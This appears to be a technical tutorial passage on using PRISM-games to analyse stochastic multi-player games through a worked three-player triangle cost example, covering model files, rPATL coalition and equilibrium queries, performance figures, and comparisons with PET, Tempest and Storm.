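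PRISM and PRISM-games have separate version numbers. PRISM's download page lists 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, as the current version. PRISM's news page announced PRISM-games 3.2.2 in January 2026, but in June the PRISM-games download page still listed 3.2.1, from January 2024, as current. PRISM-games 3.2.2 is older than PRISM 4.11, so it probably lacks features that were new in 4.11, such as discounted rewards.

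### Why PRISM alone is not enough

The model types in PRISM's manual include Markov chains, where every step is random, and Markov decision processes, where a player also makes choices. Other types add clocks, hidden information or uncertain probabilities, or leave out probabilities. In a Markov decision process, PRISM can find the lowest or highest expected cost, but it treats all choices as if a single player made them.

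In the triangle, the lowest cost to player 1 from a would then be 3, because player 2 would cooperate by ending the game at b. The highest would be infinite, because player 1 would help to keep the token circling. Both differ from the value of player 1's coalition game, which is 6, because in that game player 1 minimises the cost while the others maximise it.

PRISM-games supports three kinds of game, according to the PRISM-games home page:

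- turn-based stochastic games, the kind described in the previous two sections;
- concurrent stochastic games, where the players choose their actions simultaneously;
- turn-based probabilistic timed games, where moves can also depend on clocks.

### The triangle as a model file

A model consists of variables and commands. A command has the form `[action] guard -> update;`, where the guard is the condition under which the action is available and the update gives the new values of the variables. In this model of the triangle, the variable s records the position of the token:

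```
smg

player p1 [a_pass], [a_end], [stay] endplayer
player p2 [b_pass], [b_end] endplayer
player p3 [c_pass], [c_end] endplayer

module token
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = a, 1 = b, 2 = c, 3 = t
  [a_pass] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [a_end]  s=0 -> (s'=3);
  [b_pass] s=1 -> (s'=2);
  [b_end]  s=1 -> (s'=3);
  [c_pass] s=2 -> (s'=0);
  [c_end]  s=2 -> (s'=3);
  [stay]   s=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=3;

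rewards "cost1"
  [a_pass] true : 1;  [a_end] true : 6;
  [b_pass] true : 1;  [b_end] true : 2;
  [c_pass] true : 1;  [c_end] true : 3;
endrewards

rewards "cost2"
  [a_pass] true : 1;  [a_end] true : 2;
  [b_pass] true : 1;  [b_end] true : 5;
  [c_pass] true : 1;  [c_end] true : 1;
endrewards

rewards "cost3"
  [a_pass] true : 1;  [a_end] true : 2;
  [b_pass] true : 1;  [b_end] true : 1;
  [c_pass] true : 1;  [c_end] true : 4;
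endrewards
```

The keyword `smg` stands for "stochastic multi-player game". The three `player` blocks assign each action to a player, and PRISM-games checks that all the actions available in a state belong to the same player. The loop at t also has to belong to a player, so `stay` is assigned to player 1, which doesn't affect the costs. PRISM uses the term "rewards" for costs too.

To make player 1's exit unreliable, as in the section on random outcomes, it is enough to change one command:

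```
[a_end] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=0);
```

### One query per player

Users write their questions in a language based on rPATL, short for "probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards". It combines ATL's coalition operator with an operator P for probabilities and an operator R for expected rewards. The query for player 1 is

```
<<p1>> R{"cost1"}min=? [ F "goal" ]
```

The double angle brackets list the players who work together, here only player 1. `R{"cost1"}` selects the reward structure, `min=?` returns the lowest expected total that these players can guarantee, and `F "goal"` means "until the token reaches the goal". PRISM-games builds the coalition game from the query, so the same model file works for all three players.

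The following answers come from the hand calculations in earlier sections, not from a run of the program:

| Query | From a | From b | From c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<<p1>> R{"cost1"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| `<<p2>> R{"cost2"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| `<<p3>> R{"cost3"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| first query, with the unreliable exit | 12 | 14 | 13 |

By default the program reports only the value in the initial state. For the original triangle that value is 6 in all three games, so checking it would not expose a mix-up between the reward structures. Wrapping the query in a filter prints the value in every state: `filter(printall, <<p1>> R{"cost1"}min=? [ F "goal" ])`.

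Replacing `min=?` with a bound makes the answer true or false. From a, player 1 can guarantee `<=6` but not `<=5`. Queries can also contain other queries. In *PRISM-games*, a talk at a seminar on stochastic games, Parker (2024) gives the example of two robots that minimise the expected time for a joint task while ensuring that one of them can always return reliably to base.

If player 1 has a hard budget, the user can add a variable that tracks the cost so far and ask for the highest probability of reaching the goal within the budget. With the unreliable exit and a budget of 18, player 1 can make three attempts from a, so this probability should be 7/8.

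### Adding helpers

The angle brackets can name several players, who then all work for the same objective. This shows how much player 1 would gain from the others' help. For the original triangle, the values from a are:

| Players who minimise player 1's cost | Value from a | Play if the others oppose them |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 | 6 | a → t |
| players 1 and 3 | 5 | a → b → c → t |
| players 1 and 2 | 3 | a → b → t |
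| all three | 3 | a → b → t |

Player 2 can help player 1 more than player 3 can, and once player 2 cooperates, player 3's help adds nothing. Adding a member to a group can never make its result worse, because the group doesn't have to use the new member's help.

Chen and colleagues also extend the logic to check whether any coalition within a given budget can achieve a goal, where each player has a price. If each price is 1 and the budget is 2, only the coalition of players 1 and 2 can limit player 1's cost to 3 when play starts at a. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier results for ATL make such searches NP-hard, even when the goal concerns only a probability.

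Chen and colleagues used coalition queries to examine a protocol for *microgrids*, neighbourhoods that generate some of their own electricity. A household that wants to run an appliance does so immediately if the current cost of energy is below an agreed limit. Otherwise it runs the appliance with an agreed probability, which helps avoid peaks in demand. The researchers asked whether households would gain by ignoring the limit.

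The researchers let a coalition C choose freely while the other households followed the protocol. They computed the highest expected reward C could guarantee, divided it by the number of households in C, and repeated this for coalitions of different sizes. The protocol had a weakness because a household could gain by deviating alone. Adding a penalty for deviation reversed the incentive.

In another of their case studies, sensors have to reach a joint decision. If every message costs 1, the lowest expected number of messages before the sensors agree is the value of a minimum-cost reachability game. Repeating the query for coalitions of one sensor, two sensors and so on shows how much cooperation helps. Chen and colleagues found unexpected trade-offs in the algorithm's performance when they compared strategies for the sensors.

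The sensor models are small but grow quickly, from 1,240 states for three sensors to 11,645 for four and 100,032 for five. Checking a query about the probability of success within a fixed number of steps took 6.4 seconds on the largest model. The model and query files for these case studies are on PRISM's *FMSD paper* page.

### Missing targets and negative costs

A plain `F` in a reward query uses the infinity convention, so the expected cost is infinite if the token might never arrive. `Fc` selects the accumulated convention and `F0` the zero convention. In the triangle, `F` and `Fc` give the same answers because every move has a positive cost, so circling forever has infinite cost under both conventions. If some cycle has zero cost, using `Fc` instead of `F` may give a value that is too low.

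In *PRISM-games*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017) define rewards as non-negative numbers. PRISM's manual also requires all accumulated rewards to be non-negative. However, a concurrent game on the PRISM-games examples page gives a player −1 for losing a round of rock-paper-scissors. The negative reward causes no problem in this example because the query sums the rewards over a fixed number of rounds, so the total cannot decrease without limit.

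Brihaye and colleagues wrote an add-on to PRISM-games that handles negative costs in games without chance. However, none of the release announcements on PRISM's news page lists it as a feature of the standard program.

If no cycle has a negative total, Gallai's technique can make all the costs non-negative before the user writes the model. Negative cycles need a different approach, which works if all values are finite and no move is random:

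1. Add a variable that counts down from a deadline of k moves, and send the token to a dead end if time runs out.
2. Add W, the largest absolute value of any cost, to the cost of every move.
3. When the token reaches the target, charge another W for every unused move.

No cost is now negative, and the total cost of every play that arrives in time is exactly kW higher. If k is at least the number of rounds value iteration needs, subtracting kW from the answer gives the original value. In the two-vertex example with W = 3, k = 7 is enough. The answer from v₂ should be 18, which gives the correct value of 18 − 7 · 3 = −3.

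For the enlarged model, PRISM-games finds the step-indexed strategy from the section on strategies, because each state now includes the number of moves left. The method is practical only for small costs, since the numbers of states and rounds both grow with W.

### When the program stops

PRISM-games mostly uses value iteration. The version that Chen and colleagues describe stops once a round changes every value by less than a threshold ε, which the user can set. PRISM's long-standing default is 10⁻⁶, applied to the relative rather than the absolute change. As the previous section showed, neither test bounds the error.

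In the case studies, a stricter threshold took little extra computation. Chen and colleagues varied ε between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰, and each tenfold reduction added about the same number of rounds, apart from some irregularity at large values of ε. The triangle with the unreliable exit behaves the same way, with three or four more rounds for each extra decimal digit.

Ordinary PRISM offers an independent check, because fixing one side's strategy leaves a one-player problem. To check player 1's strategy of always trying to leave from a:

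1. Change `smg` to `mdp` and delete the `player` blocks.
2. Delete the command `a_pass`, which the strategy never uses.
3. Ask for `R{"cost1"}max=? [ F "goal" ]`.

With the unreliable exit, the answer from a should be 12, the highest average cost that the others can force on player 1. You can check the coalition's strategy by restoring `a_pass`, deleting `b_end` and `c_end`, and asking for the minimum instead. This should also be 12, which proves that the value is 12 and that both strategies are optimal from a. Since version 4.4, released in 2017, PRISM has included interval iteration, which approaches the answer to such one-player problems from above and below.

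### Getting the strategies out

Users can generate a strategy in the graphical interface by right-clicking the query and opening the "Strategies" menu, according to the PRISM-games instructions. The simulator then shows the strategy's choice in each state as the user steps through the game. An entry of `1->1.0` means the strategy picks choice number 1 with probability 1. The command-line version can write the strategy to a file, including in the "dot" format for drawing graphs.

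Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the program returns memoryless strategies without random choices for queries about reaching a target at any time, and finite-memory strategies for queries with a step limit. They say the memoryless case covers all three reward conventions, but under `F0` some games have no optimal memoryless strategy, because a player may have to remember how much reward it has collected.

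The strategy covers only the players named in the query. In the exported graphs on the examples page, the named player follows its optimal strategy and all of the opponent's choices remain open. To get the coalition's strategy against player 1, a user has to ask a second question from the coalition's side:

```
<<p2,p3>> R{"cost1"}max=? [ F "goal" ]
```

The coalition's query keeps player 1's reward structure but replaces `min` with `max`. Because the game is determined, this query has the same value as player 1's. In the original triangle, the coalition's strategy should have player 2 pass at b and player 3 pass at c. A full set of strategies for three players therefore takes six queries, two for each coalition game.

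PRISM-games can also combine a strategy with the game to produce a new model, in which the chosen player always follows that strategy. Suppose player 1 always ends the game at a, as its own coalition-game strategy prescribes. Running player 2's query on the new model should give:

| Player 2's value | From a | From b | From c |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 may do anything | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| player 1 always ends the game | 2 | 4 | 3 |

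Player 2's best choice at b also changes. Ending the game there still costs 5, but passing to player 3 now costs at most 4, because the token reaches t on player 1's next turn at the latest. Player 2 therefore does better by abandoning its coalition-game strategy if it knows that player 1 will stick to its own.

### How large can the games be?

The largest model in the early experiments was the microgrid with seven households. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *PRISM-games*, the first paper about the tool, published in 2013, report that checking its 6.2 million states took 1,055 seconds. The times below, from a 2.8 GHz computer with 32 GB of memory, are those in the longer paper by the same group:

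| Model | Players | States | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgrid | 5 | 743,904 | 14.5 s | 61.9 s |
| microgrid | 6 | 2,384,369 | 55.0 s | 221.7 s |
| microgrid | 7 | 6,241,312 | 210.7 s | 1,054.8 s |
| team formation | 5 | 907,993 | 13.6 s | 11.2 s |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the number of players does not directly affect the solution time, because every query leads to a two-player game. More players usually mean more states, though. They say the time grows roughly linearly with the number of states, but between the first and third microgrid models the states increase about 8-fold and the checking time 17-fold.

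The time needed to check a game also depends on its structure. The team-formation model has more states than the smallest microgrid model but takes less than a fifth of the time to check. It has no cycles, so value iteration finishes after a limited number of rounds, whatever the threshold.

By 2024, Parker described turn-based games with about ten million states as easily solvable. PRISM-games 3.2, released in November 2023, can also represent such games symbolically, using decision diagrams that store repeated structure once. Parker reports big gains on some models, and more compact strategies.

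Queries with several objectives are much harder to solve. For example, a group of players may want to keep its expected energy use below one limit and its expected travel time below another. For each state, PRISM-games must then compute a region of achievable combinations instead of a single number. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' experiments, solving a model of a self-driving car with three objectives and only 501 states took 2,603 seconds.

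When such queries involve expected totals, they also require the game to end with probability 1 whatever the players do. The triangle does not meet this requirement because the token can circle forever.

### Simultaneous moves

Turn-based models can give the opponent too much information. In one case study, two investors decide when to invest, and a market can bar one of them from investing. In a turn-based model, the market can see the investors' decisions before it chooses whom to bar. Parker calls the result too pessimistic because it depends on an unrealistic strategy for the market. In a concurrent model, all three decide at once, and the investors can guarantee more.

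PRISM-games has supported concurrent games since version 3.0, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *PRISM-games 3.0*. A concurrent model starts with `csg` instead of `smg`, and a command can list one action per player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, `[r1,p2]` describes what happens if player 1 chooses rock and player 2 chooses paper.

Value iteration still works, but at every state the program must build a *matrix game* instead of just taking the minimum or maximum over one player's actions. The matrix has a row for each action of one side and a column for each action of the other, and each entry is the expected result if the two sides choose that pair. The value of this game becomes the state's new value.

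Suppose player 2 wants to be the first to win a round of rock-paper-scissors, and let x be the probability that it can guarantee. With player 2's actions as rows, the matrix is:

| | Player 1: rock | Player 1: paper | Player 1: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2: rock | x | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2: paper | 1 | x | 0 |
| Player 2: scissors | 0 | 1 | x |

A draw gives x, the value of the game, because the players start again. Player 2 has to randomise because player 1 could beat any fixed choice. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 gives player 2 (1 + x)/3 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 can stop player 2 from getting more by doing the same. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and so on, approaching 1/2, the solution of x = (1 + x)/3.

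For expected costs, each entry is the cost of the pair of actions plus the average value of the next state. Parker identifies solving a linear program for every state in every round as the main bottleneck and gives a practical limit of about three million states. In a doctoral thesis on concurrent games, Santos notes that the results are exact for queries with a fixed time limit and approximate for those without one.

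### Asking for an equilibrium

A coalition query assumes that everyone outside the angle brackets is hostile. For concurrent games, PRISM-games can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, in which every player pursues its own goal. A colon separates the players or groups, and each has its own objective:

```
<<p1:p2>>max=? ( P[ F sent1=2 ] + P[ F sent2=2 ] )
```

This query comes from an example on the PRISM-games website in which two users share a wireless channel. Each wants to send two messages and has enough energy for two attempts. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 if only one user transmits. If both transmit at once, there is a 0.75 probability that both messages get through; otherwise, neither does.

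In the equilibrium that PRISM-games finds, one user waits until the other has finished or can no longer succeed. Each then has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 of sending both messages. If they always transmitted at the same time, the probability would be only 0.75², or about 0.56. A coalition query for player 1 would treat player 2 as an opponent that uses its energy to jam player 1, even though this would ruin player 2's own chances.

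A game can have many equilibria, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. By default, it looks for a *social-welfare* equilibrium, which has the best sum of the players' results. In the triangle, the lowest total cost from a is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, when player 1 ends the game immediately (a → t). This play is an equilibrium outcome, so the rule selects it. Player 1 has the highest cost, although its cost would be only 3 in the equilibrium where player 2 ends the game.

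Version 3.2 added a *social-fairness* rule, which makes the players' results as equal as possible, and *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared random signal determines each player's recommended action and no player gains by disobeying. For instance, the users of a wireless channel could toss a coin to decide who transmits first. Parker reports that the program finds correlated equilibria 4 to 20 times faster than Nash equilibria.

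The exported file for an equilibrium contains every player's choices, unlike the file for a coalition query. These choices don't protect a player against opponents who act differently, so a designer who needs a guarantee should still run the coalition query.

Equilibrium queries are also more limited. With two players or groups, the program can handle about two million states, but with three or more it has to solve nonlinear problems and scales less well. The algorithms assume that play ends with probability 1, which again excludes the original triangle. A modeller could meet this requirement by limiting how many times the token can go round.

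### PET, Tempest and Storm

PRISM-games is the natural choice for minimum expected cost because the main alternatives focus on other objectives. PET, the Partial Exploration Tool, solves turn-based stochastic games for the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states and for long-run averages. It gives guaranteed error bounds, which the ordinary stopping test in PRISM-games does not. It can also save time by exploring only the part of a game that affects the answer.

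Storm is a fast general-purpose program that does much of what PRISM does. In 2017, Kwiatkowska and colleagues listed it as a tool without support for stochastic games. Tempest extends Storm to turn-based stochastic games with safety and long-run average objectives. It is mainly meant for building *shields*, which monitor a running system and block or replace actions that would violate a requirement.

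The tools for long-run averages could still help with negative costs when no move is random. The test in the previous section reduces checking whether the value is below α to checking whether a mean-payoff value is negative. If the costs and α are whole numbers, a negative mean-payoff value is at most −1/|V|, so an approximation with an error below 1/(2|V|) is enough to decide. If a tool accepts only non-negative numbers, the user can add a large enough constant to every cost and subtract it from the resulting average.

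The January 2026 releases of PRISM and PRISM-games also make it easier to move models between tools, because they support the Unified Markov Binary format, which other probabilistic model checkers can read.
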